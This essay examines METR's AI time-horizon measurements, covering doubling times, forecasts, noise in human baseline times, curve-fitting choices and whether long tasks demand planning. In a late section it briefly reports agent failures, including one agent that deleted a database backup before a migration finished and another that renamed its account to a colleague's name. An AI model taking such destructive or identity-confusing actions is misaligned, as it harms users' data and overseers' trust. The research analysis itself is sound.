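The longer tasks are harder to time, and according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is understandable, since METR would have to pay several experts for weeks of work to time a single task, and some would give up. But the longer the measured horizon gets, the more it depends on these estimates, and if they are too high for the longest tasks, growth will look faster than it is.

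### Exponential or faster

If growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If it is faster than exponential ("superexponential"), each doubling takes less time than the last. The two are close at first and then diverge widely. For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all future doublings together would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within that time. If every doubling took four months instead, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in 40 months, from 40 hours to roughly 20 years of one person's work.

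METR fits an exponential curve to the measured horizon over time. For its March 2025 paper, it compared this curve with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted the models released up to then much better. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at some maximum, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of that maximum.

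METR made that comparison before the models that sped up the trend came out. When it refitted the whole period with TH1.1, a straight line fit the points slightly less well than it had with TH1, as one would expect if the trend were starting to bend upward. The doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 are also shorter than the long-run figure on both suites. But a single speedup around 2024, from one exponential to a steeper one, would produce the same pattern, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

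#### Why growth might keep accelerating

Cotra gives a reason to expect the horizon to grow without limit, based on how work divides. People can hardly share a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, splits somewhat more easily, but the parts keep interfering with each other. A month-long software project splits fairly well, and a team may even benefit from writing down how the pieces fit together. Projects that take years of work nearly always break down into smaller milestones. On this view there are very few tasks that are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. (Cotra allows that a mathematician who spends a year on a hard conjecture may be an exception.)

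If that were entirely right, agents that could consistently do tasks of, say, 80 hours could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on large projects rely on a sense of the bigger picture that no list of tickets captures. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might itself be a two-month task. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so Cotra thinks this approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

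If most long projects split fairly well, METR will also have trouble finding long tasks that count, because it excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A project that would take one person a year but a large team three weeks would count as three weeks. Horizons would look shorter under that measure, and they might also grow more slowly.

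Another possible cause of acceleration is that AI systems now help to build their successors. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, METR mainly found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has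 already crossed this threshold, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This is evidence about the pace of progress at one company, and METR did not measure it with time horizons. It does show how doubling times could keep shrinking. Whether they will depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research as much as the last one did, and a twofold speedup over one period can't establish that.

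#### Why the speedup might not last

The recent rate of growth may have a temporary cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI found no comparable speedup on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no access to external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. METR's suites consist of the kind of task on which Epoch AI found acceleration. Developers can raise reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets to a large one only once, and if this increase steepened the trend, growth could drop back afterward.

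Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this story, in which reinforcement learning produces sudden leaps. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonably compelling case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers did scale up reinforcement learning greatly and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on TH1. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress than before but no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about half a year later.

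Predictions of superexponential growth have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a superexponential curve for the 80% horizon. In the forum thread where tdo posted GPT-5's results, another reader pointed out that this curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The reader did not expect a model with eight times that horizon before the end of the year, and seems to have been right. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR measured in 2025, at 5.3 hours. If its curve was as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about an hour.

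The measurements fit a single acceleration around 2024 better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the November 2026 figure should have been well under January's 89 days, but it was about 110. The change of suite weakens that comparison, and so does the scale, because equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By their account, the growth in 2025 was more impressive than the chart suggests.

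### How forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might be faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

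Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That was more than half the distance to 24 hours, counted in doublings, with more than ten months of the year left. In early March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

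In November, The Information reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours. That is the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and less than half of the March guess. So the January forecast was too low, but Cotra may have overcorrected in March after a single striking and very uncertain result. The comparison is imperfect because TH2 has different tasks from TH1.1 and METR had not necessarily measured the year's strongest models.

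Forecasts that reach further ahead depend even more on the doubling time. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* projects that, if the trend continues, AI will reach tasks that take an expert a month sometime between 2027 and 2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) around July 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around the start of 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, both early in that range.

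Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to this way of forecasting. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do tasks assigned by their own employees. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those on real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the extrapolated chart predicts, so the gap has been widening.

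The comparison has two limitations. First, Naam derived the benchmark-side horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so any error in the conversion carries over. Second, some of the tasks that employees hand to AI may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If nobody could do a fifth of the tasks at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon.

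Mowshowitz and Naam reach opposite verdicts on *AI 2027* from evidence published in the same month. Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and judges that the world is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at the length of the tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google, and judges that the scenario overstates what AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right if AI can double the pace of research without being able to do long pieces of it alone. Anthropic has not published data like OpenAI's, and Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

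## How uncertain the estimates are, and whether human time measures difficulty

All of these forecasts start from METR's horizons, and each horizon combines an estimate of how long the tasks take people with an estimate of the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to one half. Large errors in either estimate would undermine the inference from long tasks to planning. The inference could fail even if both estimates were exactly right, because a task that takes a person a long time isn't necessarily hard for an AI agent.

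### Errors in the human times

METR timed people on only five of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that, across the whole suite, METR relies on an expert's estimate of how long people take for 29 percent of tasks.

Alexander Barry tried to measure the noise in these numbers in a METR note of March 2026. Barry compared the times of different people who had finished the same task, and compared METR's advance estimates of task length with later measurements. About 80 percent of single attempts came within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates came within a factor of four. Averaging the times of three successful baseliners would bring 80 percent of tasks within a factor of about 1.8 under the same noise model, but most of the longest tasks have no baseliners. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic,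 2025) reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Noise like this biases the longest estimates upward. If METR overstates some lengths and understates others, the tasks it lists as longest will mostly be ones it overstated, and an agent that completes them gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The other correction added noise on purpose, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6. Barry put little weight on the exact figure because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

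The baseliners may also have been slow as a group. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks the average baseliner earned more by working slowly. Witkin also notes that METR's own software maintainers were much faster than the baseliners, and concludes that the horizons are inflated, possibly by a lot.

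The pay argument implies that horizons look too long, but not by how much, since nobody has run the same tasks under a different pay scheme. It also doesn't account for METR dropping failed human attempts, which makes horizons look too short. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

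Witkin is right that METR's published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. METR computes them by resampling the tasks and the agent's runs while holding every task's length fixed. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, has the same gap, and Moss warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result. Witkin expected intervals for the human times to be enormous. But when ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, the intervals widened by only 14 percent. That figure covers random error and would miss a bias shared by all the baseliners.

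### Few tasks and sensitive curves

In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about five, but TH1 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours, which were mostly hacking contests. Its published horizon of 59 minutes balances these two results, and one or two more successes would have raised it noticeably. Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's post that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create.

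With so few tasks near a model's limit, the horizon depends a lot on how METR fits the success curve. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting contained a mistake. METR meant to pick, for each agent, the horizon h and steepness b that make its successes and failures most probable, but its program also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of b. Such penalties, called regularization, are used to keep estimates away from extremes. This one made every curve slightly too flat, and for a strong agent a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, for example, its curve reaches 50 percent at eight hours with a steepness of 1 and at about 11 hours with a steepness of 0.8. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less.

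The corrected fit is still very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9 percent chance of success on a ten-second task and the agent fails, that failure counts about ten times as heavily against the curve as a failure on a task with even odds. The fit accommodates such failures by flattening the whole curve. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

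Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, which changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Of the eleven, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

Witkin also worries that models may have memorized answers, since about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Barry tested this by refitting with only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, in either direction, which is evidence against widespread memorization. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell to about seven hours, mostly because the refit excluded its high scores on RE-Bench's machine learning tasks, which are all public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong on this type of task in general, so Barry suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks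 can affect the estimate. Barry counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, a smaller share than Witkin's, so some tasks with public solutions may have remained in the refit.

The table shows what happens to Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under Barry's alternatives.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
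| One steepness for every agent | a little over 8 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours |

Every alternative lowers the estimate, though counting failed human attempts would raise it again. The alternative estimates all fall within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions, and METR's interval already allows for that choice.

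### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that in TH1 the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in tasks' average success rates for AI agents. Much of that comes from the contrast between tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several hours. Without the very short tasks, the figure falls to about 51 percent, although the slope of the relationship hardly changes. So human time predicts difficulty fairly well on average but poorly for any single task.

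Human time can also fail completely to predict whether a model will succeed, even within software. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should be a decent proxy for the hours they take. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, still didn't know why.

Nguyen and Fithian examine the relationship more closely by estimating each task's difficulty from the agents' own results. They use item response theory, the method from psychological testing that METR adapted. In its simplest form,

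ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − βd

where p is the chance that an agent completes a task, a is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and β is a constant shared by all agents. A task that only the strongest agents complete gets a high d, and a task that weak agents also complete gets a low one, however long either takes a person. The method finds the abilities and difficulties together, as the values that make the observed results most probable.

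METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line, by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replace the line with a spline, a smooth curve made by joining simpler curves, and require only that difficulty never fall as human time increases. They let a task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and let tasks from the same family share part of that deviation. They also account for the fact that an agent's repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. If runs were independent, an agent would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 percent of tasks. The observed figure is 83 percent, so eight runs of one task give much less information than one run of each of eight different tasks.

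The spline, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models, is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, whether they take a person 3 minutes or 25.

An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the spline reaches the difficulty where that agent has a 50% chance of success. Where the spline is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit of difficulty, while everywhere else each doubling of human time adds one unit. An agent that improves by half a unit could then go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, a fifteenfold increase. The same improvement anywhere else would multiply its horizon by about 1.4. This is why Nguyen and Fithian find the step from 3 minutes to 30 so much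 easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

They tested their curves on task families left out of the fit, and the curves predicted results better than their version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95 percent interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction mostly changes the starting point of the recent growth.

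The unequal steps affect METR's published chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's ability a, suitably rescaled, instead of its horizon, the points land almost exactly where METR's do. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have produced a chart that shows ability well but has inaccurate labels in minutes across the middle. Readers can still compare distances on the chart if they treat them as differences in ability on METR's tasks.

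Nguyen and Fithian treat these issues as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the property people take it to measure. They test whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal steps in human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number is enough to describe an agent's ability, and that human time means the same thing across tasks. Their finding that human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software suite as a whole depends on those assumptions.

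They also see no reason for the straight-line pattern to continue past 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. The curve could flatten again, so that horizons rise sharply with little real progress, or steepen, so that real progress looks like a stall. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update ends with "getting harder to measure". METR estimated most of the human times in its new suite, so a flat stretch there would be hard to distinguish from bad estimates.

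### Project Euler

A similar comparison with recorded human times is possible in mathematics. Project Euler is a website of problems that combine mathematics and programming, and it records how long after a problem's publication each registered user solves it. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analyzed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 recent problems. For human time they took the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers, because slower solvers may have started late.

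Holmes and Schmitt tested a conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that AI systems search for solutions much faster than people, but that their search grows more steeply as problems get harder. Under this conjecture, machine effort equals a × (human time)^b, with b greater than 1. They measured effort as the number of tokens a model generated on a problem, including its failed attempts, divided by its number of successes. The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations they could fit. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long takes that model only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

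This comparison excludes problems that a model solved less than half the time, which are the ones where its effort might have risen sharply. With the cutoff at 25 or 75 percent, b stayed below 1 for the three strongest models, but no cutoff can include problems that a model never solved.

One of several explanations Holmes and Schmitt suggest is that people spend much of their time on these problems writing and debugging code, which models do very quickly. In their example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. Some tasks take people a long time because of work that an agent does quickly, and completing those tasks is weaker evidence of what the agent can do.

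Even so, success fell steadily as human time rose. Fitting METR's type of curve gave GPT-5.4 a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours and Opus 4.6 one of 3.4 hours. The best horizon doubled about every 75 days over roughly a year, though that estimate comes from only seven models. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon. The problems are different, and so are the people who were timed. One of the five fastest solvers on a competitive website does far more work in an hour than a typical METR baseliner.

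### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Even if METR had a perfect curve and perfect human times, it would still be unclear how much better one agent is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but exam marks aren't. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

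Lewis finds it absurd to treat capability as proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.6 more than doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, so that one step would count as more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially largely because the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. An exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks might take a PhD student an hour, but few people would call the student a hundred times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of capability, and AI has improved at a fairly steady rate while its horizon grew exponentially.

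Consistent with this reading, the share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, and Lewis calculates that each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Other curves produce the same exponential trend, and the fit doesn't use release dates, so the trend is not an artifact of METR's logistic curve, despite a common suspicion that it is. It appears because models' scores rose at a steady rate on tasks that METR had spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length. The trend therefore depends partly on METR's choice of tasks and partly on how fast AI improved.

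Lewis makes a more damaging argument, that the speedup since 2024 may be an artifact of the mix of tasks. The easiest quarter of TH1.1 consists of the very short tasks, and most of the rest comes from HCAST. The trend bends upward at about the point where models finished the very short tasks and moved on to HCAST. HCAST tasks may separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones more sharply, because they require several steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps 35 percent of the time, while a model with 95 percent accuracy per step completes them 60 percent of the time. Steady progress would then look like acceleration as models moved from one set of tasks to the other. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks bends at a similar time, but Lewis thinks that could be the same artifact, since many new and harder reasoning benchmarks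 appeared then.

In that case, the earlier, slower rate would not be a fair baseline for the recent doubling times, though these could still accurately describe results on HCAST-type tasks.

### The trend and the single horizon

An error that stretches every task by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If baseliners took twice as long as they should have, every horizon is double what it should be, and the line on METR's chart is higher but has the same slope. With a doubling time of 196 days, even a tenfold error would shift the date at which agents reach a given length by less than two years. That is why ErnestScribbler could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent.

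Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. A ten-second task can't be done much faster, but the right specialist might finish an eight-hour task in one hour. Better baseliners would therefore reduce the times for long tasks most, and real growth would turn out slower than measured. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they are, which could bias the estimate the other way. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

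Kwa responds in a note for METR that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length can't change the long-run doubling time by much. Kwa also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

A rough calculation from the horizons in the previous section's table supports both. It assumes that METR overstated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two and measured the older models' horizons correctly.

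| Growth up to Opus 4.5, starting from | Doublings as measured | Doublings if Opus 4.5's horizon is half as long | Increase in doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 13.2 | 12.2 | 8 percent |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 20 percent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 2.4 | 1.4 | about 70 percent |

The estimated long-run trend barely changes, but estimated growth within 2025 becomes much slower. Using a doubling time of 89 or 110 days to argue that progress is accelerating means relying on the part of the record that a few badly estimated long tasks could distort.

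Defenders of the trend also point out that other benchmarks show similar growth. In a reply to readers at Transformer, which ran the essay, Witkin answers that those benchmarks have the same faults as METR's: annotators often guess the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. Holmes and Schmitt still found very fast growth on Project Euler, where the human times come from the site's own records rather than annotators' guesses. But AI companies train heavily on mathematics too, so Witkin's last objection still applies.

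Kwa is much less confident in the estimate for any individual model than in the long-run trend. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a task that METR mistimed affects both models' estimates. But Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the last one. The results Kwa stands behind are that task length doubles every six or seven months over the long run, and the projection from this that agents would reach tasks of a working month by 2030, though they now seem likely to get there sooner.

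Carlsmith's definition sets no threshold in hours, so the inference from task length to planning ability is much the same whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 6 hours or 12. It matters more that a task can take a person an afternoon either because it needs careful planning or because it needs a lot of typing.

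## Whether longer tasks require more planning

Inferring planning ability from task length assumes that tasks which take people longer also require more planning. But the time a task takes a person is easy to confuse with the number of actions the agent takes, the number of steps that build on earlier steps, and how far ahead the agent has to look to choose its next step well. Any of these four quantities can be large while the others are small.

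### Four quantities

Human time covers everything a person does during a task, including reading the instructions, thinking, typing and waiting for programs to run.

The number of actions depends on the agent as well as the task, so *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest actions that a perfect agent would need. By this count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 online takes eight actions, though a clumsy agent might take 50. The number of actions also isn't proportional to the time a person needs. METR's longer tasks took people hours, but Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on them, with a lot of reasoning before each one.

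*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term dependency depth for the number of steps in the longest chain where each step builds on the last. Renaming a hundred unrelated items takes many steps but has almost no depth. Changing a database's layout, and then the storage code, interface and client program that rely on it, takes fewer steps but has more depth.

Lookahead, or how far ahead one must look when making a choice, is also different from depth. A treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next can have a depth of 20 and require no lookahead. A cook with one oven and a dinner at seven may have only five things to do but still need to look ahead, because whether the first choice at four o'clock was good depends on the last dish.

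Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described to Rein a measure by the researcher Cassidy Laidlaw that comes close to measuring lookahead. It starts with a player that acts at random. Each round then finds the best move, assuming the previous round's player makes all later moves. As Filan recalled, the number of rounds needed before the player does well is a very good predictor of whether AI can learn a game by trial and reward. The method requires a defined reward, so it would be hard to apply to a software project.

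Of the four quantities, lookahead is the closest to forming a plan in Carlsmith's sense. Dependency depth relates more to executing a plan, because an agent far down a chain of dependent steps has to remember what it did earlier and fix any mistakes.

### What human time tracks

The table gives rough judgments for four kinds of task.

| Task | Human time | Agent's actions | Dependency depth | Lookahead |
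|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming something by hand in 100 files | hours | one or a few | almost none | none |
| Fixing faults that appear one after another | hours | dozens | deep | short |
| Rebuilding a program against a test suite | weeks | very many | moderate | some, for the program's structure |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | unknown | millions of messages | deep | long, for the main construction |

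Some work takes people a long time only because they read and type slowly. Someone who renames an item in 100 files has to open each one, while an agent can change them all with a single command. METR's rule that a task must be a coherent unit excludes the clearest cases, but a coherent task can still include slow reading and typing, such as the two hours of coding that follow half an hour of thought in Holmes and Schmitt's example.

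When each fix in a debugging task exposes a new fault, the time a person needs rises with the number of faults they must fix in sequence. They can't plan the repairs in advance because each fault is hidden until the previous one is fixed. They only have to look far enough ahead to choose the next test, but they also have to remember what has already failed, understand how the system works, and drop wrong explanations. METR thinks of its typical task of several hours this way, so a long time horizon is better evidence of these skills than of foresight.

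Rebuilding a program is a less clear case. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, a model must recreate a program without seeing its source code. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions failed one test out of 2,001. Epoch AI and METR believe a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

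The tests remove much of the need to plan ahead, because the agent can run its version, see which outputs differ, and work on those. Yet the benchmark's makers, quoted in Import AI (2026), say that a full rebuild "requires devising a structure for the entire program", and a bad structure chosen early makes later commands harder to add. At release, Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Those failures could mean that structure matters more as programs grow, or only that larger programs have more places for small errors when the output has to match exactly.

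The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is the hardest of the four to classify. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

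This task has no human completion time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, but that figure reflects the number of failed attempts as well as the length of the proof. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each if divided evenly among 10,000 agents. The work could therefore have been done without any one agent planning all of it.

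OpenAI's staff supplied much of the long-range direction. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which flows stay smooth and other groups the versions in which flows break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, and the group that succeeded had received this help.

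The basic strategy was also older. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows that break down by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but together they needed a force that was not smooth. The agents had to make the combined force smooth, which takes a lot of lookahead because a layer is acceptable only if the force is still smooth once the infinitely many later layers are added.

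Blind search could hardly have found such a construction, so the agents must have judged which directions were promising. But ten thousand agents can also try many ideas and keep the one that works, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how often they did that rather than foresee that an idea would work.

### The case for a link

An agent that forgets its goal or does things in the wrong order can still finish a short task, but on a long one the mistake can spoil later steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before the transfer was complete, which left it no way to recover.

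They also gradually lengthened short tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Over more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success fell as the tasks grew, and planning and memory errors became the dominant kinds of failure. A language model classified the failures. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed well with human experts, who agreed less well with one another. In two of the settings, they lengthened tasks by combining independent ones, which METR would count as separate tasks. The shift toward planning errors is therefore better evidence about handling several goals at once than about planning far ahead.

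Early mistakes seem to matter a lot. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their first error. The median error came 18 percent of the way into the run, usually as a wrong decision or an invented fact, and the failure typically became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. They also describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

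These are failures to revise a plan, and agents seem to have improved at revision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues at METR, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. METR staff read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, released about a year later. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of GPT-4's failures and two of o1's. Revision is part of executing a plan, so this supports the link between task length and planning.

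The same sample gives less support to the idea that poor foresight limits agents. METR classified only 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's as "poor planning/tool choice", compared with 8 and 16 as giving up too early. Either the agents planned well enough for these tasks, or the tasks didn't require much planning. The counts can't show which explanation is right, because they are small and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

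More direct evidence comes from tests in which an agent must build on its own earlier work. Peng and colleagues report results from ChainSWE, which has 100 chains of software bugs that an agent must fix in order. The average success rate per bug was 58.9 percent when the agent started each bug from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5 percent when it started from its own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures in one setting were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct copy. So dependence on earlier work makes long tasks harder than their parts. An agent that planned ahead would presumably leave the code in better shape, but the drop could also come from errors it never noticed.

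### What can replace foresight

Knowledge is the most obvious substitute for planning. An agent that has read about a hundred similar problems can recall an approach instead of working one out. Epoch AI acknowledges that models probably saw the source code of its benchmark's programs during training. Its screen for memorization suggests that this didn't drive the results, since models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized. But a model can know how a type of program is usually written without remembering any particular program's code.

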